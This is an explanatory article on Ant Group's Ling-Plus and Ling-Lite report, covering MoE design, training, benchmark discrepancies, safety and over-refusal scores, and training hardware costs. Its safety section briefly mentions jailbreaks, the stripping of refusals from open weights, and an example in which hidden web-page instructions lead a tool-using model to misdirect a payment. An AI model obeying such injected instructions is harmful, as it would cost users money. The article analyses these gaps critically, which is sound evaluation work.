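# Ant Group's Ling Technical Report of March 2025 and What It Says About Safety

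## What did Ant Group publish, and what are Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus?

Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus are two large language models that Ant Group released in March 2025. Ant Group is a Chinese financial-technology company that is affiliated with the e-commerce group Alibaba and owns the payment service Alipay, according to *All about Ant Group's Ling-1T*. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Training improves these predictions by adjusting numbers in the model called parameters. Ling-Lite has 16.8 billion parameters and Ling-Plus has 290 billion.

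Ant's Ling Team explains how it built the models in a technical report, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which it posted on the preprint server arXiv on 7 March and revised on 10 March. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication, and the title refers to saving computation. The team's main finding is that a model of nearly 300 billion parameters can be trained without top-end chips, which cuts computing costs by about 20%. Most of the report covers engineering, such as how to keep a long training run stable and how to move it between different kinds of chip. Safety takes up one short subsection of test results.

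Ant also put the weights, meaning the parameter values, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under inclusionAI, its home for open-source AI projects. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ling*, lists Ling-Plus in a base version, which has been through only the first stage of training, and a chat version that answers questions. The MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the work with almost no conditions. Open weights let outsiders run and modify a model, but they do not reveal its training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Ling* page lists the pre-training datasets for a later model in the series as undisclosed.

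### Mixture of Experts

Both models use a Mixture of Experts (MoE) design. A language model is usually a stack of layers, each containing a feed-forward network, and these networks hold most of the model's parameters. In a "dense" model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Ling-Plus uses 28.8 billion of its 290 billion parameters for any one token (just under 10%), and Ling-Lite uses 2.75 billion of its 16.8 billion (about 16%).

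Take a token as it arrives at one of these layers in Ling-Plus, in the form of a list of numbers, h. A small network, the router R, computes one score for each expert, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

p = softmax(R(h))

The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights, runs h through those experts alone, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

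o = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the k experts with the largest pᵢ

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The experts outside the top k do no computing for this token, which is where the saving comes from. The Ling models then add the output of one further expert, the shared expert, through which every token passes:

o′ = o + E_share(h)

In *Every FLOP Counts*, the team used more experts than the original MoE designs and made each one proportionally smaller so that it could specialise. A small expert has little room to specialise if it must also learn the general skills every token needs, so the shared expert handles those.

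The design reduces computation but not memory use. The next token may need different experts, so all 290 billion parameters have to stay loaded, which takes about 580 gigabytes at two bytes each.

It also brings a failure of its own. If the router happens to favour a few experts early on, those experts get most of the training and the imbalance feeds itself. The team's main remedy at the start of training was to mix noise into the router's scores. At step i of a warm-up lasting W steps, the score the model uses is

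ŝ = αs + (1 − α)(μ + σε), with α = i/W

where s is the router's real score, μ and σ are the running mean and spread of such scores, and ε is a random number. At the first step the choice of expert is close to a lottery, and by step W the router alone decides. Two small penalties during training, one on uneven loads and one on very large router scores, keep the balance afterwards.

### Training, from raw text to chat model

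In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The corpus held about 9 trillion tokens: 5.5 trillion of English, 2.5 trillion of code and 1 trillion of Chinese. Most of the material came from public sources such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The team removed duplicates and toxic text, graded the rest with over 300 quality measures, and tested new data on smaller models before using it to train the large ones.

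The team trained Ling-Plus on these 9 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 4,000 tokens. Occasionally the loss, a measure of prediction error, jumped. The training system then skipped that update and put the text back in the queue to retry later. If the jump persisted, the system lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change in each update. A second stage of 150 billion tokens extended the sequences to 16,000 tokens. In the last stage, called annealing, the team lowered the learning rate almost to zero and trained the model on only the cleanest data.

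The Ling Technical Report states that the finished models can take in up to 16,000 tokens of text, while inclusionAI gives 64,000 on the model card. The report's main support for the longer figure is a "needle in a haystack" test, in which Ling-Plus had to find a fact planted in a long document. It did so almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens, but finding one fact is much easier than reasoning over the whole text.

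A standard rule of thumb gives the computing that the main run took. For each token, the forward pass costs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about four. With 28.8 billion active parameters and 9 trillion tokens:

6 × 28.8 billion × 9 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with all 290 billion parameters active would have needed ten times as many. The rule leaves out failed runs and preliminary experiments, so Ant's actual total was higher. The long-context stage adds less than 2%.

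That factor of ten overstates the gain from MoE, because a dense model of 290 billion parameters would also have learned more from the same text. A fairer measure is how much computing each design needs to reach the same loss. For *Every FLOP Counts*, the team trained small models of both kinds, fitted a curve to each set, and found that MoE needed about a third as much computing. The curves put the advantage above 3.5 times at 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of Ling-Plus. But the largest of the small runs used 3 × 10²⁰ operations, some 5,000 times fewer than the main run, so the higher figure is a very long extrapolation.

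A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Two further kinds of training teach it to do so. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers. The Ling team started with one to two million examples from human annotators and open collections, then expanded the set by having language models write new prompts and candidate answers. It filtered the results differently for each subject. Code had to run and pass tests, a program recomputed the mathematics, and for logic puzzles the team kept the answer that most attempts agreed on. Another language model then judged the remaining examples against a checklist.

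The other kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In its standard form it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood beforehand. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

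The Ling team ran DPO in two phases. The first was meant to improve authenticity, relevance, harmlessness and instruction following, and a language model and a separate reward model scored the candidate answers. The second was meant to make reasoning steadier. For questions with a definite answer, the team used problems that the model got right only some of the time, for example in 20% to 60% of attempts. A known weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall while the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The team added a small term to keep good answers from losing probability.

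A further round of DPO dealt only with the format of answers. It used pairs with identical reasoning but different layouts, and computed the loss only on the layout. On questions from the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, ordinary DPO raised the score from 51.65 to 57.14, and the format round raised it to 63.74. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the score barely changed, going from 44.30 to 43.41 and then to 44.89. So a good part of the gaokao gain came from presenting answers in a form the marking could accept rather than from better mathematics.

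### Results, and the models that followed

Ling-Plus was a strong open model for early 2025, though not the strongest. The team compared it mainly with two other Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V2.5. The results table lists Ling-Plus twice, once for each of two kinds of chip. Its scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were 67.57 and 67.92, between DeepSeek's 64.47 and Qwen's 70.77. The three models rank in the same order on MATH, a mathematics test. Ling-Lite trails the comparable small Qwen model on most tests but scores higher on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, by 77.99 to 71.16.

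Both models did best at tool use. A model uses a tool by writing a correctly formed request to another program, such as a search engine. The team generated a large amount of training data for this, including invented tools and over 30,000 instruction templates. On BFCL-v2, a test of such requests, Ling-Plus scored about 75, against 73.39 for Qwen and 58.24 for DeepSeek. It also led on T-eval. On Nexus, the third tool test, it came behind Qwen and Meta's Llama 3.1, so it leads Qwen only narrowly overall.

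Comparing Ling-Plus with DeepSeek-V2.5 makes it look stronger than a comparison with DeepSeek-V3 would. DeepSeek had already released V3, but none of the comparison tables includes it. *Every FLOP Counts* describes V3 as the most advanced open-source model of the time and concedes that the Ling-Plus base model is inferior to it.

There is also a discrepancy inside the report. Two bar charts near the front show six headline scores for each Ling model, and the detailed tables further back cover the same six tests. The numbers differ:

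| Test | Ling-Plus, chart | Ling-Plus, table (two columns) | Ling-Lite, chart | Ling-Lite, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 67.74 | 67.57 / 67.92 | 49.12 | 49.19 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.55 | 43.81 / 42.55 | 28.28 | 28.66 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.68 | 26.79 / 25.89 | 18.75 | 15.18 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 33.33 / 26.67 | 13.33 | 6.67 |
| BFCL-v2 (tool use) | 75.39 | 74.90 / 75.65 | 67.53 | 67.92 |
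| C-Eval (Chinese) | 87.1 | 86.87 / 86.55 | 73.06 | 73.63 |

Only one of the twelve Ling scores in the charts, the 42.55 on GPQA, matches the tables, while all 42 scores for the rival models do. Rounding can't explain the differences, and neither can a general change in testing method, which would have changed the rivals' scores too. The most likely explanation is that the team retested the Ling models, or tested slightly different versions of them, and updated only one set of numbers.

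Most of the gaps between the chart and the table are too small to matter. The largest are on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. Ling-Plus solved six problems in the chart and ten or eight in the table, while Ling-Lite solved four in the chart and two in the table. Because the chart gives Ling-Plus a lower score than the table and Ling-Lite a higher one, the errors are evidence against a deliberate attempt to make the models look better. But they change the rankings. On AIME, Ling-Plus is behind DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 in the chart and ahead of every rival in the table. On LiveCodeBench, Ling-Lite beats the small Qwen model (16.96) in the chart and loses to it in the table. A difference of two or three AIME problems anywhere in the report probably deserves no weight.

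Ant has since released several successors to both models. inclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, from October 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active, and the much smaller Ling-3.0-flash followed in July 2026 with 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to Ant Group's *Ling*. The newest release, Ling-3.2-air, also accepts images and video, and Ant published its weights on 24 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026).

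## What does the report say about safety, and do its numbers support it?

The Ling team mentions safety twice in its account of training, both times briefly. It removed "toxic or undesirable content" from the raw pre-training text, but does not define either word, explain the filter or say how much it removed. Harmlessness is also one of four aims in the first phase of DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The team does not give the instructions for the judge model that helped score the candidate answers, or explain how it weighed harmlessness against the other three aims. *Every FLOP Counts* contains no safety dataset, no policy on harmful requests and no rule for when the model should refuse.

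Readers also can't tell whether the harmlessness training worked. The report gives scores from before and after DPO on seven benchmarks, all of them exams or mathematics tests. It gives safety scores only for the finished chat model, so nobody outside Ant can tell whether they result from the text filter, the fine-tuning examples or DPO.

### The four tests

The report's safety subsection covers four tests. Two measure how safely a model answers, and two measure how often it refuses harmless questions.

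Arena Safety uses 803 questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The team drew them at random from the part that OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text such as hate speech, sexual content and threats of violence, had marked as risky. Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, then judged each model's answers. The score, called the safe-response rate, is the share of answers classified as safe. Real people typed these questions, which is a strength. But the pool depends on what the moderation tool flags, so it can include harmless questions with ugly wording and miss polite requests for help with a crime.

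CValues consists of 1,711 multiple-choice questions about responsible conduct in a Chinese context. A high score shows that the model can recognise the responsible answer, but it may still write a worse one when a user asks it a question directly.

A model that refused every request would do perfectly on Arena Safety and be useless. That is why a safety score needs a measure of over-refusal beside it. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless question because it looks risky, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. The Ling team cites Röttger and colleagues, the makers of XSTest, for the finding that training a model to be more harmless can make it less helpful. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that models easily mistake for risky ones, and OR-Bench-Hard-1k has 1,000 more difficult ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether each answer was a refusal. The score is the non-refusal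 rate, so higher is better on all four tests:

| Model | Arena Safety | CValues | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard-1k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus | 89.50 | 96.09 | 98.40 | 90.24 | 93.56 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 75.50 | 96.26 | 97.20 | 91.96 | 90.23 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.50 | 96.26 | 98.80 | 77.15 | 91.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.50 | 93.52 | 100.00 | 60.11 | 83.53 |

The team reports no check of either judge model against human raters. How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers and misses a share m of the unsafe ones. A model whose true safe-response rate is s then gets

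measured rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)m

and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − m. If f and m are both 5%, a true gap of 10 points comes out as 9. Mistakes like these blur the differences between models but do not reverse them. It would be worse if the error rates varied from model to model, for example because the judge reads one model's style of answer more harshly. A Meta judge might favour a Meta model, but any such bias was too weak to lift Llama-3.1 above third place on Arena Safety.

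### Is it the best trade-off?

The Ling Technical Report concludes that Ling-Plus has "a better overall trade-off between safety and refusal" than its rivals, based on its average score across four tests. That average is 2.4 points higher than Qwen's and 3.3 higher than DeepSeek's, but Ling-Plus comes first on none of the individual tests. This doesn't contradict the conclusion, since a model with a good trade-off could easily be second or third on every test. However, it means the result depends heavily on how the tests are combined.

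Arena Safety and OR-Bench decide which model has the highest average. The four models are within three points of each other on CValues and on XSTest, but they spread over 17 points on Arena Safety and 32 on OR-Bench. Qwen averages less than Ling-Plus because it refused 23% of the harmless questions in OR-Bench, and DeepSeek does because a quarter of its answers on Arena Safety were unsafe. Without OR-Bench, Qwen would lead Ling-Plus by 95.85 to 94.66. Without Arena Safety, DeepSeek would lead Ling-Plus by 95.14 to 94.91. Ling-Plus would still have the highest average if either CValues or XSTest were dropped instead.

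The weighting can also shift between safety and over-refusal. Let w be the total weight on the two safety tests, split equally between them, with the remaining 1 − w split equally between the two over-refusal tests. The combined scores are

Ling-Plus: 92.80w + 94.32(1 − w)

Qwen: 94.38w + 87.98(1 − w)

Qwen overtakes Ling-Plus when w, the weight on safety, passes about 0.80, so that one point of safety is worth more than four points of non-refusal. DeepSeek overtakes it only when w falls below about 0.04. The team's claim therefore holds over a wide range of weights and doesn't depend on weighting the two equally. But a weight above 0.80 could be reasonable for a chatbot inside a payment app, which is Ant's business. On Arena Safety, 10.5% of Ling-Plus's answers were unsafe, against 7.5% of Qwen's.

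The two over-refusal tests also rank the models differently. Llama-3.1 ranks first on XSTest, where it answered every question, and last on OR-Bench, where it refused 40% of them. DeepSeek has the best score on OR-Bench and the worst on XSTest, so the team's remark that DeepSeek models show "the least false refusal" is true only of OR-Bench. The credit a model gets in the average for low over-refusal comes mostly from its result on the 1,000 questions in OR-Bench.

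### Scores that do not fit the question counts

When a judge marks each answer as right or wrong, the score has to be a whole number divided by the number of questions. The XSTest scores meet this condition, since they correspond to 246, 243, 247 and 250 answers out of 250. The scores on the other three tests do not all fit the question counts that the team gives.

All four Arena Safety scores are multiples of 0.5, and none of them can come from 803 questions without extra rounding. For example, one score is 89.50%, but 718 safe answers would give 89.41% and 719 would give 89.54%. With 200 questions, all four scores are possible, as 179, 151, 185 and 161 safe answers. The team may have used a smaller sample than it describes, or it may have rounded the results from 803 questions to the nearest half point, though it gives finer decimals everywhere else in the table.

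The difference matters for the comparison with Qwen. The standard error of a gap between two models, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two safe-response rates and n is the number of questions. With 200 questions this comes to 2.9 points, so Qwen's lead of 3 points could easily be luck. With 803 it is 1.4 points, and the lead would just pass the usual test of significance. DeepSeek's deficit of 14 points is too large for chance in either case.

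The CValues scores have a smaller problem. Two of the three distinct scores, 96.09 and 93.52, are impossible with 1,711 questions, but all three are possible with 1,712, so the count of 1,711 is probably off by one. With 1,712 questions, Ling-Plus got only three fewer right than Qwen and DeepSeek.

A percentage of OR-Bench's 1,000 questions can have at most one decimal place, but the reported scores are 90.24, 91.96, 77.15 and 60.11. The second decimal could come from averaging several runs or from leaving out answers that GPT-4o failed to grade. The team tested its base models in a single run but doesn't state how many runs it used for the safety tests. Ling-Plus leads Qwen by 13 points on this benchmark, far too much for either explanation to erase.

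None of this points to misconduct. The averages are calculated correctly from the four test scores, and the odd counts affect every model, with no obvious benefit to Ling-Plus. The average scores of Ling-Plus and Qwen differ by 2.4 points, and the 95% margin of error for that gap is only about 1.7 points even with just 200 Arena questions. But an outsider trying to repeat the tests would not know how many questions to use, and the team does not list the ones it drew for Arena Safety.

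The labels on the safety table also conflict. The caption describes a comparison of Ling-Lite with other models, but the column heading and the discussion refer to Ling-Plus. The caption is almost certainly the mistake. If so, *Every FLOP Counts* contains no safety scores for Ling-Lite, the model that far more people have the hardware to run. The team reports general results for two versions of Ling-Plus, trained on different chips, but gives only one set of safety scores and does not identify which version took the tests. GPT-4o is compared with the Ling models in the general results but appears in the safety tests only as a judge.

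### What the team left out

All four tests use ready-made questions, and the team does not describe any attempt to trick the model. It reports no tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse, for example by wrapping a request in a story. Users who want harmful help often try them. The team also reports no red-teaming, in which experts spend days or weeks looking for ways to make a model misbehave. Nor did it publish any test of dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Refusal rates can't replace such a test because they don't measure what the model could do once somebody gets past the refusals.

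The gap matters most for tool use, where the Ling models do best. The team trained them to call search and local-service tools from Alipay's agents, and notes that tool use lets language models work as agents and control robots. A model with tools can do harm without writing an unsafe sentence, and neither Arena Safety nor CValues would detect that harm. For example, the model might send money to the wrong account because a web page it was reading contained hidden instructions.

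Ant released the weights openly, and a modest amount of extra training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. The safety table covers only a chat version, but Ant also released the base model, which never went through DPO. The team discusses none of this in the report. On the original model card, inclusionAI presents open release purely as a benefit and refers readers to the technical report for evaluation results.

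Ant had people who knew about adversarial testing. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international standards body, published a method for testing the security of large language models, and Ant had led the drafting. The method grades attacks by strength, and the strongest are by someone who can see inside the model, as anyone can when its weights are open. The Ling Technical Report includes no results from this method.

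*Every FLOP Counts* is an engineering report about training on mixed hardware, so readers would not expect it to make a safety case. The law did not require more either. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes once training passes 10²⁵ operations. Ling-Plus took about a sixth of that amount, and the duties began to apply only in August 2025, five months after the report came out. These facts explain the omissions well, but they are a weaker defense of the claim about the best trade-off, which the team chose to make and which readers will naturally take as a statement about safety in general.

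China's own rules require tests more like the team's four. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets requirements for generative AI services open to the Chinese public. A provider must sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same topics since November 2025.

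Ling-Plus's published scores can't show whether it would pass. It refused 1.6% of the questions in XSTest and 9.8% in OR-Bench, so whether it met a 5% limit would depend on which questions the provider used. The Chinese requirements also apply to services, not to publishing weights. Ant may well have run the official tests on a product built with Ling, but *Every FLOP Counts* contains no such results.

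### Safety in the later Ling documents

Ant has published less about the safety of Ling's answers since then. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the next generation, introduces three models, the largest of which is Ling-1T. The team ran 36 benchmarks on the finished models, but the report contains no results on safety, refusals or red-teaming. One group of tests is labelled "alignment", but these tests measure how well a model writes, holds a long conversation and satisfies a judge of answer quality. The report also uses the phrase "training safety" to refer to rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic.

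The stated aims no longer include harmlessness either. For open-ended tasks, the Ling 2.0 team had a judge model compare several answers to the same prompt in pairs and pick each winner according to a written guide. The guide's listed criteria include clarity, creativity, emotional resonance and accuracy, but not harmlessness. The team may have trained for harmlessness without mentioning it. Ling-1T, like Ling-Plus, falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It has 51 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. InclusionAI's model card for Ling-1T lists "role confusion" and occasional lapses in following instructions among the model's limitations, and gives no safety results.

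The model cards from 2026 are more mixed. *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, Ant Group's card for a finance model, lists only finance, spreadsheet and agent benchmarks, but it warns that a professional should review the model's valuations and investment conclusions.

inclusionAI's *Ling3-SingProbe* is the one card with real safety numbers, and they belong to an add-on. SingProbe is a small network of 3.2 million parameters that reads the internal activity of another model, Ling-3.0-tiny, at three of its layers while it writes. After every token it scores the user's intent, the risk that the answer is unsafe and the risk that the model is making something up. Because it reuses work the model has already done, it slows writing by less than 0.5%. On eight benchmarks of unsafe answers it reached an F1 score of 0.851, against 0.849 for a much larger dedicated safety model from the Qwen family. F1 runs from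 0 to 1 and combines how many unsafe answers a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. SingProbe raised false alarms on only 0.07% of harmless answers.

Its developers, the Sing Team, add in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) that the scores also help predict whether upcoming text will be unsafe. An operator could use them to steer the model away from a bad answer before it is finished. This is more serious safety engineering than anything in the 2025 report. But the results measure how well the probe spots unsafe text, not how often Ling-3.0-tiny produces it. The probe is also a separate download that works only with that model, so anyone who runs the open weights can leave it out.

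## Which chips trained Ling-Plus, and where does the 20% saving come from?

The Ling team trained its models on five kinds of accelerator (chips built for AI computation). *Every FLOP Counts* calls them Devices A to E, without naming their makers, and lists them in a table from most to least available. Peak speed is in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. FP8 is an eight-bit number format that speeds up arithmetic on chips designed for it. The last two columns below, which are not in the paper, show the hourly price divided by peak speed and the chip that best fits the figures.

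| Device | Peak teraFLOPS | Memory (GB) | RMB per hour | FP8 | RMB per peak petaFLOPS-hour | Likely chip (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | No | 18.9 | Huawei Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | No | 37.5 | Alibaba PPU (weak match) |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | No | 32.1 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | Yes | 27.8 | Nvidia H800 or H100 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | Yes | 38.4 | Nvidia H20 |

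### Identifying the chips

Devices C and D are the easiest to identify. Their figures exactly match those in *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models with Huawei chips, which lists Nvidia's A100 and A800 at 312 teraFLOPS and its H800 at 989, all with 80 GB of memory. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Ant's table doesn't give link speeds, so it can't show which version Ant used. Device D is more likely an H800 than an H100, because in *FLARE*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a diagnostic tool that runs in Ant's own training cluster and that they tested on 1,024 H800s. Chinese companies could also buy the H800 legally for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

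Nvidia's H20, another chip for the Chinese market, has a peak of 148 teraFLOPS, within one teraFLOPS of Device E's, and the same 96 GB of memory. The H20 is slow at training, but according to IFP, it is 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model.

Device A is harder to identify because Huawei has never published chip-level specifications for the Ascend 910B, as *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) points out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used technical documents for the chips and their servers to identify at least four models of the 910B, with peaks from 280 to 400 teraFLOPS. Three of the four have 64 GB of memory. The *MindVL* table lists one of them, the 910B2, at 376 teraFLOPS, less than 2% above Device A. But one die of the later Ascend 910C fits almost as well, at 378.9 teraFLOPS and 64 GB according to *Ascend to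 Science* (2026). The 910B is more likely given the timing, since the 910C was still Huawei's newest chip in spring 2025.

The Ling report's wording also suggests that Device A is not an Nvidia chip. The team ran a "Megatron vendor version" on it. Megatron is Nvidia's software for training large models, so the phrase makes most sense if another chipmaker had adapted the software to its own hardware.

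The match for B is much weaker. Alibaba's PPU, also called the Zhenwu 810E, has 96 GB of memory, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026), and Ant is an Alibaba affiliate. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo* notes that Chinese state television showed some of the chip's specifications in September 2025, but no raw performance figures. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* gives the successor 600 teraFLOPS and three times the performance of the previous generation, which would put the PPU at about 200 teraFLOPS, not B's 120.

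If all five matches are right, three of the chips are American and two are Chinese. The team states that it pre-trained Ling-Plus on all five hardware configurations but doesn't give the number of tokens each one processed, so readers can't tell from *Every FLOP Counts* whether Ling-Plus was trained largely on Chinese chips. Device A ranks first for availability, which makes heavy use of it plausible, but the team could have used it mostly for other work.

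### Where the 20% comes from

The team estimates that training Ling-Plus on one trillion tokens costs 6.35 million RMB on Device D and about 5.08 million on "a lower-specification hardware system". For the full 9 trillion tokens, the totals are about 57 million and 46 million RMB, or roughly $8 million and $6.3 million. The team doesn't identify the devices in the cheaper system or their proportions.

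Both estimates are for the same model, so the saving has nothing to do with the Mixture of Experts design, which lowers both bills. Two things can produce it: the price of a chip relative to its peak speed, and the share of that peak the chip reaches in practice, called utilisation. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, a trillion tokens take 1.73 × 10²³ operations. A chip running at exactly one petaFLOPS would need 48,000 hours for that. Therefore

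cost per trillion tokens = 48,000 × c / u

where c is the price per peak petaFLOPS-hour and u is the utilisation. For Device D, c is 27.8 RMB and the cost is 6.35 million, so u is about 21%.

At the same utilisation, only Device A would be cheaper than D. It would cost about 4.3 million RMB per trillion tokens, a saving of 32%, while B, C and E would all cost more than D. To reach 5.08 million RMB on its own, each device would need this utilisation:

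| Device | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|
| A | 18% |
| C | 30% |
| B | 35% |
| E | 36% |

The saving therefore depends on Device A or on much better utilisation of the other chips. Better utilisation is plausible. *EDiT* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an Ant paper on distributed training, reports about 200 teraFLOPS per chip, or 64% of the peak, for a dense 7-billion-parameter model on A100s. A large MoE model uses less of the peak because its chips spend more time exchanging data, but 30% on Device C looks achievable. Fast chips also tend to use a smaller share of their peak. By the figures in *MindVL*, the H800 has only about half as much memory bandwidth per teraFLOPS as the A100, so it more easily runs short of data.

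Still, Device A is the simpler explanation. It is the most available and by far the cheapest for its peak speed, and the team publishes scores for a version of Ling-Plus it associates with A. An 18% utilisation, a little below D's, is also about what would be expected of a Huawei chip with less mature software.

The 21% figure for D is low enough to be somewhat suspicious. At 27.5 RMB an hour, 6.35 million RMB buys about 231,000 hours. DeepSeek reported 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens for V3, which has more active parameters (37 billion) than Ling-Plus. By the same rule of thumb, DeepSeek reached about 35% of the chip's standard peak, helped by FP8 arithmetic and a model designed around the H800. At that rate, Ling-Plus would have cost about 3.9 million RMB per trillion tokens on Device D, well below the 5.08 million for the cheaper system. The 20% saving is therefore relative to Ant's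 own efficiency on D, and a team that used its H800s as efficiently as DeepSeek did might save nothing by switching to the cheaper system.

The saving is also sensitive to hourly prices. The team calls these a "fair cost" but doesn't explain whether they are rents, purchase costs spread over time or something else. If the cheaper system consisted only of Device A, the saving would disappear if A cost 8.75 RMB an hour instead of 7, or if D cost 22 instead of 27.5. The team also doesn't itemise engineering work, failed runs or staff. Leaving these out overstates the saving, since most of the extra engineering went into making unfamiliar chips work.

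### Making different chips work

In ordinary distributed training, each chip processes its own batch of text and works out a gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change. The chips then average their gradients, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

EDiT, the method from Cheng and colleagues, makes the chips wait for each other less often. Chips in the same machine have fast links, so they split one copy of the model and communicate constantly. Different machines train separately and average their parameters only occasionally, every 128 steps in the main experiments. They average one layer at a time during the next forward pass, so most of the communication happens while the chips are computing.

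Machines that train separately for so long can drift apart, especially if one of them meets a batch of bad data. At each synchronisation, EDiT measures the size Gᵢ of the change that each worker i has made to its parameters. It discards changes that are abnormally large by that worker's recent standards, and weights the rest by

wᵢ = exp(−Gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Gⱼ)

so that bigger changes count for less. It then caps the combined change. If every worker looks abnormal, the model goes back to the last synchronised version.

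Synchronising after a fixed number of steps still wastes time when chips differ in speed. Suppose one chip takes one second per step and another takes two. After 128 steps, the fast chip waits 128 seconds for the slow one. A variant of EDiT instead synchronises at fixed time intervals, for example every 600 seconds. In that time the fast chip completes 600 steps and the slow one 300, and no chip waits longer than the slowest chip takes to finish one step.

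The evidence for EDiT comes from much smaller models than Ling-Plus. Cheng and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on at most 64 A100s. At the largest size, under normal conditions, EDiT was about 5% faster than ordinary training and the clock-based variant about 6% faster. The advantage grew when they paused one machine at each step to imitate a slow one, but they did not mix chips from different makers. On a model with one billion parameters, the clock-based variant averaged 43.90 over eight benchmarks, against 44.60 for ordinary training and 44.82 for standard EDiT, so its extra speed may come with slightly lower quality.

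*Every FLOP Counts* gives a far larger figure, 66.1%, but describes it inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the largest reduction in training time. In the section on EDiT, it is the gain in speed that the method would approach as the number of chips grows, which would shorten training by only about 40%. The paper gives no synchronisation interval or measured gain for the Ling-Plus run, so EDiT's contribution to the final cost is unknown.

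Long runs also need a quick way to find faults. Cui and colleagues found that over three months, Ant's cluster of more than 6,000 GPUs ran 3,047 jobs and had 127 errors and 135 slowdowns. Their tool, which the Ling team calls XPUTimer, times a few important operations, such as matrix multiplication, communication between chips and data loading. Recording everything would be impractical, because PyTorch's standard profiler wrote 5.5 GB per training step for a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. XPUTimer slowed training by only 0.43% on average in the published tests, which all used Nvidia chips. When a job hangs, the tool inspects the stalled communication operation to find the faulty machine, so engineers don't have to test machines group by group. It can also trace a lasting slowdown to a change in the code.

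Faulty hardware can damage the model as well as delay its training. The Ling team found that malfunctioning accelerators and slow machines could cause some of the sudden jumps in loss, so its skip-and-retry rule guarded against hardware problems as well as bad text.

The hardest problem was getting different chips to produce the same results. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. In an MoE model, a tiny difference in a router score can send a token to a different expert. The team checked that basic operations such as matrix multiplication agreed across platforms before moving large-scale training to the new hardware, but the loss curves still diverged.

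To find out why, the team compared the full forward pass on both platforms, module by module, until the results matched. It fixed differences in how the software split calculations between chips and in how it computed the small penalties that balance the experts. It also fixed errors in some communication operations. It then checked the backward pass the same way and found errors in the gradients, particularly in the router. Some of these problems were bugs rather than rounding differences, and each could look harmless when tested alone. The team doesn't say how long the repairs took or how much training it had to repeat. Both figures would help show the real cost of switching chips.

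### Ling-Plus on Devices A and D

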